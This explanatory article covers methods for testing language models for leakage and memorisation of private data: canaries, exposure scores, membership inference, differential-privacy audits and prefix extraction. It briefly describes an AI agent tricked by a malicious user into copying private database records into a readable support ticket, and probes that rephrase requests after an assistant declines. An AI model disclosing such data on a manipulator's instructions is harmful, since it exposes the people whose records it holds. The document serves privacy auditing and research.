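# Testing language models for data leakage and memorisation: single prompts and multi-turn conversations

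## What counts as a leak, and the parts of a leak test

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. When the model is in use, the companies that deploy it give it further material, such as instructions, customers' files and the conversation so far. Data leakage is the disclosure of either kind of material to someone who should not receive it. In a leak test, testers try to cause such a disclosure under controlled conditions and work out whether any apparent disclosure is real.

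In one invented example, a man retyping an old walking-club notice gives a chatbot the words "For the spring outing, ring Joan Tilley on", and the chatbot adds her seven-digit home number, which was on a web page in its training data. In a second invented example, a pharmacy runs a telephone assistant whose instructions include notes on the customers due to collect medicine that day. A caller asks whether her order is ready. The assistant replies that it is, and that her neighbour can come in too, now that the insulin for his diabetes has arrived.

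Joan Tilley's number came from the model's weights, the billions of numerical settings that training adjusts, so taking the web page down now would not remove it. The neighbour's diagnosis came from the supplied context, which is everything the model receives when it answers: instructions, conversation history, retrieved documents, stored memories and the current message. The pharmacy could stop that leak by deleting a line from the context. The pharmacist may see the diagnosis but the caller may not, so a test of this kind needs a rule about who may learn what. One source of such rules is contextual integrity, the view that the norms of the original setting decide whether a disclosure is proper. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) similarly separates the risks of training, which changes the weights, from the risks of material that a model uses while it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

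In real cases, it is seldom clear where a chatbot got the personal details it gives out. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reported on a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from people trying to reach businesses. One woman, who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. In another case the number came from ChatGPT. The models might have memorised his number in training, found it on a web page, or made up a number that happened to be his. The repetition made the engineer doubt the last explanation, though a model can give the same invented number repeatedly. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) concerns details that were real but old, which could have come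 from either an old training set or an old web page.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", to take the example of Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably rank "time" highest. A separate procedure picks one token from that distribution and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole string x₁…xₙ after a context c is therefore a product:

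P(x₁…xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The picking procedure can determine whether a test finds a leak. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities (or some adjusted version of them), so answers vary. Suppose that each digit of Joan Tilley's number is one token, and that the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 at six places and 0.4 at the seventh, where one wrong digit has 0.5. Greedy decoding will never produce her number, so a tester who tries once with greedy decoding would report no leak. Sampling will produce it about once in five attempts, since 0.9⁶ × 0.4 is roughly 0.21.

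The long first stage of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on sample dialogues and on human preferences among answers to produce a chat model, which replies as an assistant and declines some requests. If a prompt contains the opening of the club notice, a base model will continue the notice, but a chat model may offer to improve the wording instead.

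Neither kind of model stores a conversation in its weights. The application resends the earlier turns with each new message, and the model processes them again. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, lists what may accompany the user's latest message: the history, passages from a document store, the output of software tools, and a summary of stored memories. Fetching passages from a store and adding them to the input is called retrieval. A model can process only a limited amount of input at once, so the application may have to cut or summarise older turns in a long conversation. The rule it uses to do this is its history policy, which determines whether a secret from the first turn is still in the input, and could therefore leak, at the thirtieth.

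### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

For leaks from the weights, the usual vocabulary blurs the difference between what a model contains and what it does. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers arguing over copyright, define three terms that separate them. A model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. The man with the club notice saw regurgitation, but a stalker who typed the same words to get the number would have carried out an extraction. In both cases, the model had memorised the number before the user typed anything.

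Security researchers often use "extraction" differently, to mean attacks that work without access to the training data. If a tester who already has the club notice enters its first line and the model produces the rest, the test shows that the model has stored that text, but not that someone without the notice could have found the right first line.

Researchers measure memorisation mostly by attempting extraction, because nobody can read the stored text off the weights. If the model produces a long passage word for word, and nothing in the prompt supplied it, the model had memorised it. If extraction fails, the model may still have memorised the passage, since the failure may be due to the wrong prompt or to a filter elsewhere in the system that blocked the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish the model from the system around it, which can check prompts on the way in and answers on the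 way out. A test of the finished product measures both together.

A model's output is poor evidence about the model if the prompt contains most of the secret, or if the tester tries prompts until one works by luck. The economist Tyler Cowen extended this objection to the whole method after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT with openings of its own articles, from a sentence to several paragraphs long, and had received hundreds of words of the continuations. Cowen joked that one can find any article on a toothpick by measuring the right part of it precisely enough and translating the result, meaning that the prompt supplies the content. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that training makes a model, unlike a neutral tool, better at producing some outputs than others. Their answer is more convincing here, because the newspaper's prompts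 did not contain the paragraphs that ChatGPT returned.

Not every recognisable output is memorised, either. Cooper and Grimmelmann's example of memorisation comes from Stable Diffusion, which produced a grainier version of one particular photograph from its training set when researchers prompted it with the name "Ann Graham Lotz". Their example of generalisation is DALL·E 3's picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, for which no original exists. This distinction suits copyright better than privacy, because a model that outputs a patient's diagnosis in new words has leaked the diagnosis without copying a sentence. For short secrets, the sensible unit is the fact itself, and Cooper and Grimmelmann allow that a model may memorise isolated facts such as social security numbers.

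### The four parts of a leak test

Any test for leakage from either source needs a secret whose value the tester knows, a way to elicit it, a detector that checks whether an output contains it, and a baseline for how often the detector would fire by chance.

Models routinely produce plausible numbers, addresses and diagnoses, so the tester must know the true value to score the output. This is easy for supplied context, because the tester writes the instructions. It is often hard for training data, because companies seldom publish what they trained on, and outside researchers fall back on text that was probably included. Some testers instead plant invented secrets, known as canaries, in the data before training. A secret can also be a fact rather than a specific string. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) places a random subset of 15 stored facts about one user in the model's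 context, gives the model a task, and tests whether the output reveals that a particular fact, such as a pregnancy, was among them, even if the output never mentions it.

This makes leaks harder to detect. The simplest detector searches the output for the exact value. It will miss Joan Tilley's number if the model spells the digits out as words, or "he'll be needing his insulin" if it is looking for "diabetes". Looser rules, or a second model acting as judge, catch more of these leaks but also raise more false alarms.

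How much the false alarms matter depends on the baseline, which is how often a model would be right by guessing. A blind guess at a seven-digit number is right one time in ten million, so a single full match is strong evidence that the model had seen the number. But if the neighbour has one of twenty equally common conditions, a model that knows nothing about him will name the right one in 5% of single guesses, and at least once in 64% of runs of twenty independent guesses. One remedy is to score the same outputs against a decoy, a value of the same form that the model has never seen. If the decoy turns up as often as the secret, guessing explains the matches.

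A single-turn test tries to elicit the secret with prompts that each start a fresh conversation. A multi-turn test sends several messages in one conversation and scores the whole exchange. Li and colleagues treat the single turn as the special case in which the conversation stops after one step, and they do not count a batch of separate prompts on one topic as multi-turn, however long the batch. They also separate fixed transcripts, in which the later messages stay the same whatever the model replies, from interactive tests, in which the next message depends on the last reply. An adaptive probe is an interactive tester, usually another model. If the pharmacy's assistant says it cannot discuss other customers, an adaptive probe can ask next which medicines came in this morning.

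Eliciting leaks over several turns also affects the rest of the test. Each reply becomes part of the context supplied for the next turn, so a detector has to distinguish a new disclosure from a repetition of something the tester typed earlier. It may also have to piece together a secret that came out in parts, such as four digits in one reply and three in another. Ten turns also give a model more chances to guess right than one, so a fair baseline must have ten turns as well.

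### What privacy research has studied

*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a position paper, argues that the two sources of leaks have had very unequal attention, because researchers have focused on the verbatim memorisation of training data and neglected more pressing risks. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger from text that appeared only a few times in a model's first stage of training is overstated, though they take memorisation during later fine-tuning seriously. To support the claim of neglect, they gathered the proceedings of eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security from 2016 to 2025. They then used GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on AI privacy and sort them into five kinds of incident.

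| Kind of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | A model repeats a phone number from its training data | 48.4% |
| Direct leakage of chats | A provider leaves its users' chat logs open to the internet | 43.6% |
| Inference of attributes | A model works out where someone took a photograph | 5.8% |
| Leakage of context | An assistant with access to a database passes its contents to an outsider | 2.0% |
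| Aggregation of attributes | A research tool finds the name of a stranger's cat, a common password-recovery answer | 0.2% |

The pharmacy's mistake belongs in the fourth row, which has about 26 papers in ten years. The second row is outside leak testing because the model plays no part in those incidents, so questioning it would not reveal them.

The authors checked the labelling by hand. On three samples of 50 papers, the filter for privacy papers was right in 96% to 100% of cases, and on a further 50 the sorting into kinds was right in 96%. This check is good enough for the large categories but provides little evidence about the small ones, because a random sample of 50 would contain about one paper on leakage of context. The categories are also broad. "Leakage of training data" includes membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data), methods for making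 models forget, and the theft of whole models, so its 48.4% share covers more than work on verbatim recall. Much of the second category is cryptography and decentralised training, which were active fields before chatbots were common.

The imbalance is hard to dispute, because even if the true share of papers on leakage of context were five times the reported one, it would be only a tenth of the total. The imbalance also varies by field. The three smallest categories make up 4.4% of the papers at machine-learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language-processing conferences. A count of papers cannot establish whether the neglected risks do more harm. To argue that they do, Mireshghallah and Li rely on incidents, including one in which a malicious user tricked an AI agent into copying private database records into a support ticket that the user could read.

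## Planted secrets: canaries and the exposure score

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced canaries, which are invented secrets that testers plant in training data. They are named after the birds that once warned coal miners of gas. The paper also introduced exposure, a score for how strongly a model has memorised a canary. Testers now also plant canaries in the stored memories of assistants, but the original method measures memorisation in the model's weights.

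The first demonstration used a small network that predicts text one character at a time. The researchers added one sentence containing the social security number 078-05-1120 to five megabytes of financial news and trained the network on the result. The network had about 600,000 weights, too few to store all that text. They stopped training before the network began to overfit, that is, before its predictions on unseen text started to get worse. When they then gave the network the sentence up to "078-", the most probable continuation was the rest of the number.

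### A canary test, step by step

The tester chooses a format with gaps, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills the gaps at random. Because the digits are random, nothing else in the training data can help a model predict them. The tester then inserts this sentence, the canary, into the training data a chosen number of times, often using several canaries repeated different numbers of times, and trains a model with the settings intended for the real model. The tester then computes the probability that the trained model assigns to the canary and every other sentence of the same format, and sorts them from most to least probable. The canary's place in this list is its rank.

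In one run by Carlini and colleagues, the canary 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates. They scored each candidate by its log-perplexity, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so lower scores mean more probable text. The canary scored 14.63 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differs from it in one digit and scored 18.56 bits, so the canary was about 15 times as probable.

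The probability alone would reveal little. Any decent model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Comparing the canary with other sentences of the same format removes this effect, and exposure puts the comparison on a scale of bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

The exposure score measures how much the model reduces the number of guesses needed to find a random secret. Without the model, finding the secret takes, on average, about half as many guesses as there are candidates. Someone with the model can guess from most to least probable and will reach the secret at its rank. The base-2 logarithm of the first number divided by the second is the exposure minus one, and Carlini and colleagues dropped the constant for convenience.

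A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so the scale runs from 0 to log₂(10,000), or 13.29 bits. Each halving of the rank adds one bit.

| Rank among 10,000 codes | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

A canary that the model has not memorised is equally likely to hold any rank in the list, so its median exposure is 1. Its mean exposure is higher, at about 1.44 bits (1/ln 2), as *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) points out. The mean is higher because the logarithm raises the score more for a high rank than it lowers it for a low one. A canary that ranks first by chance scores 12.29 bits more than one in the middle, while one that ranks last scores only one bit less. The note gives this as a reason to prefer the median.

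Chance also matters when a tester looks for the worst case among many canaries. An unmemorised canary reaches x bits of exposure with a probability of about 2⁻ˣ, so about one in 64 will reach 6 bits. If a tester plants 64 canaries and the model memorises none, there is still a 63% chance that at least one will score 6 bits or more. One such score among 64 is therefore no sign of memorisation, though a median of 6 bits would be strong evidence of it.

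Ranking every candidate is practical for four digits but not for long strings of words. Testers can instead estimate the canary's rank from a random sample of candidates, either directly or by fitting a smooth curve to the sample's scores. Exposure scores are not comparable between tests with different numbers of candidates. *TRAP* (2026), for example, applies exposure to real values from a body of text, comparing each with up to 63 others of the same type. The maximum score there is 6 bits, for a value that ranks first, but a canary that scores 6 bits in the four-digit test ranks about 156th.

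### High exposure without output

Even the maximum exposure does not mean that a model will output the secret. Exposure measures only how the secret ranks among candidates of the same form. If a model gives the planted code a probability of 0.02% and every other code about 0.01%, the planted code ranks first and scores 13.29 bits, but sampling will produce it only about once in 5,000 attempts. Greedy decoding can miss the secret at the first digit. In the experiment with the nine-digit canary, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, even though the canary, which began with 2, was the most probable complete number. A casual user would probably not have found the canary, but someone who knew its first few digits, or who used a search procedure that follows many possible continuations, could have.

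In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study published in October, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted codes in the training data of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that reads images as well as text. After 16 appearances of each code, the correct code ranked first in 199 of 216 measurements, but greedy decoding produced it in only 73. After 32 appearances, the correct code always ranked first in all four of the image-reading models they tested, and greedy decoding produced it in at least 96% of cases. Exposure can therefore detect memorisation before the secret starts to appear in ordinary output.

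### Copying a secret without memorising it

The main subject of Schwarzschild and colleagues was how far a canary result depends on the tester's own choices. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on pairs of inputs and model replies. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct reply a low probability:

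loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. The loss counts only the reply tokens, but the model can use the whole input to predict them.

In the simplest experiment, the input was a rough email and the reply was a polished version. Each canary was an email from an invented sender, such as Noel Adler, and the signature in the reply always ended with a random four-digit code. The researchers varied whether the input showed the code, replaced it with the word "redacted", or gave it in an encoded form. They planted 64 canaries among 66,176 training examples, and each appearance of a canary replaced an ordinary email to keep the amount of training the same. To test for memorisation, they used inputs with the code hidden and ranked the true code among all 10,000 possibilities.

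The researchers repeated the comparison on tasks where fine-tuning makes a model more useful. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to classify bank customers' questions, and its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 93.1%. Four Qwen3 models learned to answer questions about financial tables. Four image-reading models learned to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. The canaries for these image-reading models were longer codes, such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. There are 2⁴³ codes of that form, so the researchers ranked the true one against a sample of 19,999 others, which limits the exposure score to 14.29 bits.

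Hiding the code during training made an enormous difference. These are the median exposures, with the code hidden at test time:

| Model and task | Code redacted in training inputs | Code visible in training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 13.29 (maximum) after 16 appearances | 1.18 after 64 appearances |
| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 13.29 (maximum) after 32 appearances | 0.87 after 512 appearances |
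| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 14.29 (maximum) after 4 appearances | 1.39 after 128 appearances |

The scores in the right-hand column are what chance would produce. But the same models reproduced every planted code when the input contained it. When the researchers put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B always gave the new code, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 91.2% of cases. The models had learned to copy the code in the input, and had formed almost no link between a particular sender or screenshot and its code.

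The likely reason is that an existing model can already copy text from its input. When the code is visible, the model soon gives the right digits a probability close to 1, so the loss on them is close to zero and further repetition hardly changes the weights. When the code is redacted, the model cannot copy it and can only reduce the loss by storing the link between Noel Adler and 2893. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model trained from scratch, which cannot yet copy, might memorise even visible codes.

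Real training data contains both kinds of record. In a company's customer-service transcripts, some replies repeat an order number that the customer has just typed, while others add a home address that an employee looked up in a separate system. If the results for codes carry over, the model is much more likely to memorise the address than the order number, and a test using canaries modelled on order numbers would not detect this.

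Scrambled codes gave results between these extremes. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the screenshot showed a scrambled code and the instructions explained how to unscramble it. After four appearances, median exposure was below 2 bits when the model only had to reverse the order of characters, and 3.05 bits when it had to move each character four places along the alphabet or the digits. When it had to both reverse all eight characters and shift them, the median was 8.76 bits. The input fully determined the code in every case, but the model tended to memorise more when the code was harder to work out.

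The models mostly learned particular pairings from encoded inputs. After each code had appeared in binary 64 times, two Qwen3 models each gave all 64 trained codes correctly from their binary forms, but none of 256 new codes. Some of the conversion rule carried over, since the first digit was right for at least 220 of the new codes.

### Repetition, timing and the other canaries

Repetition raised exposure in all these tasks when the training inputs hid the code, but the number of appearances needed varied. On the email task, Qwen3-1.7B reached a median exposure of 4 bits after eight appearances. After 16, its exposure reached the maximum and greedy decoding often produced the code. On the financial task, Qwen3-14B's exposure was still 2.46 bits after 16 appearances and reached the maximum at 32. In earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs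 had fully memorised a canary after four insertions.

The timing of a canary's appearances could matter as much as their number. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight appearances of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's training. When the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) was constant, median exposure was 3.68 for early placement, 8.74 for middle and 13.29 for late. When the rate fell during training, the figures were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. A plausible explanation is that models partly forget early examples, while very small late steps leave little trace. The two training recipes also differed in their peak learning rates, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule. The screenshot experiments used the same peak rate for both schedules, and in all four models late placement again raised exposure under the constant rate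 and lowered it under the falling rate.

A canary's score also depends on which other canaries are in the data. On the financial task, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 1.07 when all the other canaries also appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared up to 256 times. That change also raised the number of canary examples from 128 to 2,720, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the other canaries and how much from having fewer ordinary examples. A more controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B changed only the position of a second group of 64 canaries and kept the training examples the same. Moving this group from just after the measured canaries to just before them raised exposure for 86% of the measured canaries, by a median of 4.77 bits.

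The cause is still uncertain. The model might learn the format from earlier canaries, but in one trial, 512 different canaries that appeared once each did not raise the median exposure of the measured group. A tester who adds canaries to get more data may be changing the quantity being measured.

All these experiments used invented codes and fine-tuning, and Schwarzschild and colleagues do not present their numbers as estimates of the risk to real records. The contrast between visible and redacted codes is still well supported, because it recurred across text and images and in models of very different sizes.

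### Membership inference and differential privacy

A tester can use membership inference to work out whether a canary was in the training data, instead of ranking it against alternatives. The tester creates a set of canaries, plants a random half and holds back the rest. After training, the tester computes the model's loss on each canary and labels those with a loss below a threshold as planted. The true-positive rate is the share of planted canaries that get this label, and the false-positive rate is the share of held-back canaries that get it.

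Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate at a low level, such as 1%, and report the true-positive rate at that level. If a tester plants 500 canaries and holds back 500, a 1% false-positive rate allows five false alarms. Random labelling at the same rate would find about five of the planted canaries, so a test that finds 248 has detected a strong trace of the training data. But it has not made the model disclose anything, because the tester already has the full text of every canary.

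Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, showed that the result depends strongly on the canary. Each of their canaries was an ordinary passage followed by a secret, usually one token long. They compared the usual choice of secret, a random token, with a token that is rare in the training data, a token that seldom follows the one before it, a token to which the model assigns a low probability, and a new token added to the model's vocabulary. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a set of conversations, new tokens gave a true-positive rate of 49.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.2% for random tokens. A tester who had used only random tokens would have concluded that the model memorised very little.

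No single canary design was best for every model. Despite their advantage elsewhere, new tokens did worse than random tokens on Llama-3.2-1B, at 28.2% against 44.2%. All the rates were much lower when the training loss covered the whole passage, as it does in pretraining, instead of only the secret. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they fell to 13.2% for new tokens and 0.8% for random ones.

Membership inference also allows auditors to check a mathematical promise about privacy. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome of training only slightly. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set of outcomes S,

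Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy loss, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each step and then adding random noise to the change. They can then prove an upper limit on ε from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

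An audit gives a lower limit. Let S be the set of trained models for which the tester would label a certain canary as planted. The definition then requires that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 1%, and ignoring δ, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to 2.7%, and an ε of 4 limits it to 54.6%. If a tester achieves 49.6%, then ε must be at least ln(0.496/0.01), or about 3.9. Real audits also allow for sampling error, so the lower bounds they report are smaller.

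Panda and colleagues audited GPT-2, a small older model, after fine-tuning it with a proven upper limit of ε = 4. Averaged over four set-ups, the audit's lower limit on ε at 95% confidence was 0.97 with new-token canaries and 0.09 with random canaries. The true value lies between the audit's limit and the proof's. If an audit's lower limit is above the proven upper limit, there is a mistake in the software or the proof, but a low result may only mean that the audit was weak. Even if all 100 of the auditors' guesses had been correct, this audit could not have established an ε above 2.99 at 99% confidence.

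New tokens are legitimate in such an audit because differential privacy must hold for every possible record. They are less useful for judging the risk to real people, whose messages do not contain tokens invented for a test. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a Google study from June, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) looked for canaries that are both realistic and easy to detect. They asked a version of Google's Gemma3 to write plausible internal emails for an American energy company, and sampled the replies at various temperatures. A higher temperature spreads the choices more evenly over the possible tokens. At 0.8 the emails read naturally, while at 2 they start sensibly and then break down into fragments of several languages.

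The researchers planted 3,000 of these emails among real, publicly released emails from the energy company Enron, and held back another 3,000. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, which corrects for text that was already probable. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to identify as planted. The researchers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked whether it produced the next ten. In this prefix test, canaries sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 were reproduced most often. The best canaries for testing whether a record was in the training data are therefore not always the best for testing whether someone could extract it.

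### When no canary leaks

Developers plant canaries to learn about the rest of their data. Carlini and colleagues did this for Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the messages of millions of users. They planted short sequences of random words between one and 10,000 times. Rare canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised it only to about 10 bits, far too little for extraction. They wrote that such results, together with limits on how much the model could learn from any small group of users, could ensure that the model was "never at risk" of exposing an individual's private word sequences.

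The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the model did not memorise random word sequences well enough for extraction at those numbers of repetitions. Extending this to every email assumes that no real message was easier to memorise than the canaries. Later work gives good reasons to doubt that assumption. Random tokens were among the weakest canaries in most of the models that Panda and colleagues tested. They argue that this helps explain why developers report little memorisation while outside researchers keep extracting training data. Developers measure the memorisation of typical random strings, while outside researchers search for whatever the model has memorised best.

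Mitchell and colleagues found a case in which the choice of canary determined whether a model passed a privacy test. They fine-tuned a small Gemma3 model with a little privacy noise, planting each canary once. They counted leakage as concerning if an attacker could identify 75% of the planted canaries at a false-positive rate of 25%. Of the six kinds of canary, only synthetic emails crossed that threshold. The other five included real Enron emails and short invented messages giving a person's name, age, address and phone number. A developer who had planted only the short messages, which look like an obvious choice for a privacy test, would have approved the model.

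Privacy risk also depends on how closely the private data resembles the model's original training data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a model whose original training data is public, on several datasets with the same privacy guarantee of ε = 8. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, membership inference averaged 0.78 for datasets resembling the original training data and 0.73 for datasets unlike it. The difference is modest, and one of the four fine-tuning methods showed the opposite pattern. The result is still a reason not to rely on very unusual canaries alone, since ordinary-looking records can be at greater risk.

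A result for one kind of release also may not apply to another. Some organisations keep the fine-tuned model private and publish only synthetic text written by it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that a canary had to occur eight times as often to be as detectable from such text as from the model itself. Models memorise strange sequences well, but these sequences seldom influence the ordinary text that a model writes, so canaries designed for testing the model can make the synthetic text seem safer than it is. The result also depends on the attack. In one comparison by Mitchell and colleagues, a simple attack based on pairs of adjacent tokens identified 1.5% of planted canaries from the synthetic text at a 1% false-positive rate, barely better than chance. When they trained a second language model on the same text and tested that model, they identified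 32.7%.

If a tester plants 64 independent canaries and extracts none of them, the true extraction rate for such canaries could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 46,000 of a million similar records would leak. Planting more canaries narrows the range of plausible rates, but the result applies only to the attack the tester used and to records like the canaries, repeated about as often and seen at similar points in training.

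The opposite inference is much safer. If a model leaks a canary that appeared three times in its training data, its training procedure can memorise at least some text after three appearances. Comparisons between training procedures are also fairly dependable when they use the same canaries. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly equal accuracy and found that one had memorised a canary far more strongly, which is a good reason to prefer the settings of the model that memorised less.

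Mitchell and colleagues describe low measured leakage as a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for calling a model private, and recommend formal protection as well. Differential privacy covers records that no tester thought to imitate, but a large ε gives a very weak guarantee. The basic guarantee applies to one record at a time, so if a phone number appears in ten emails, the limit on the privacy loss for all ten together is ten times as high.

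## Single prompts that ask a model to continue its training text

Testers can use canaries only if they can add text to the training data before training starts. Most get the model after training and have to look for text that was already in the data. They usually run a prefix test, in which they give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. The man who typed the first words of the walking-club notice accidentally ran a crude version of this test.

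### The standard test

The tester takes a 100-token passage (some 300 to 400 characters) from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The model generates 50 more tokens by greedy decoding, and the tester compares them with the 50 that follow in the original, called the suffix. Only an exact match counts as extraction, so even one misplaced comma counts as a failure. The tester repeats this for thousands of passages and reports the percentage that matched, called the extraction rate. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) that researchers routinely report such rates when they introduce a new model. Some have used prefixes of up to 500 tokens, and others have shortened both the prefix and the suffix to 32.

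The suffix has to be long because a good model can complete a familiar phrase without having memorised any particular document. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that fifty tokens are nearly always enough to rule this out, but ten are not.

The tester needs the exact wording of the passage and good reason to think that the model was trained on it. Outsiders can be sure that a passage was in the training data only for the few models whose training data is public, such as Pythia and OLMo. For other models, a failed match could mean either that the model did not memorise the passage or that it was never trained on it.

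Prefix tests suit base models. A chat model may comment on the prefix instead of continuing it, and a comment doesn't show whether the model has memorised the rest. Researchers therefore mostly run these tests on base models, and the extraction rates they report do not carry over directly to chat products.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the extraction rate rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prefix. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, so every doubling of one of these factors added a similar number of percentage points to the rate. These trends are averages, and many individual passages do not follow them. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) examined individual passages and found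 that about 30% were easier to extract from a smaller model, and 33% to 42% were easier to extract with a shorter prefix. A developer testing whether a particular record can leak should therefore try prefixes of several lengths.

### What one greedy attempt misses

As with Joan Tilley's number, greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because a single correct token narrowly fails to rank first. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from the original. If the model had chosen the correct token, every later token of the true suffix would have ranked first. The standard test counts this as a failure. Under top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the k most probable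 ones, the same model produces the exact suffix 16.2% of the time (with k = 40).

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring this probability directly, an approach known as probabilistic extraction. Let q be the probability that one sample reproduces the suffix exactly. One sample misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one exact copy = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

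If q is 0.01, a tester who draws 100 samples has a 63% chance of seeing the passage. The number of samples that gives a chance of at least p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For a 90% chance at q = 0.01, the tester needs 230 samples. The Pythia passage, with its much higher q, needs only 14.

The tester can calculate q without drawing any samples. Running the whole passage through the model once gives the probability of each suffix token given the text before it, and the product of these 50 probabilities is q. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed. The method takes no more computation than the greedy test, but it needs the model's token probabilities. A tester can get these from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but often not from a commercial product.

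A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will produce the whole 50-token suffix only 0.5% of the time. To reach 16.2%, it must average about 96% per token.

In tests on 10,000 Enron emails from the models' training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited sampling, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These higher rates describe a worst case, because they include passages that would take an enormous number of attempts to extract. The greedy rate, however, can overstate what someone could extract by sampling only a few times. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 samples per passage before the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the greedy rate.

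The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of samples. A developer who used the standard test to choose the safer model would have picked GPT-Neo, which is the wrong choice wherever users can try again.

Tiwari and Suh reached a similar conclusion with other models. Random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts per passage, depending on the data and the sampling method. For someone who could make 30 attempts, the usual extraction rate understated the leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

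An attack that takes 30 or 230 attempts is a more realistic threat if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. A stalker can ring each number the model generates until Joan Tilley answers, but someone trying to recover an unknown private letter would not know which of 230 versions was real.

### Two hundred books

An extraction rate averages over many documents, so it is of little use to someone who wrote one of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight base models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta, among others, used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random and the other half to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

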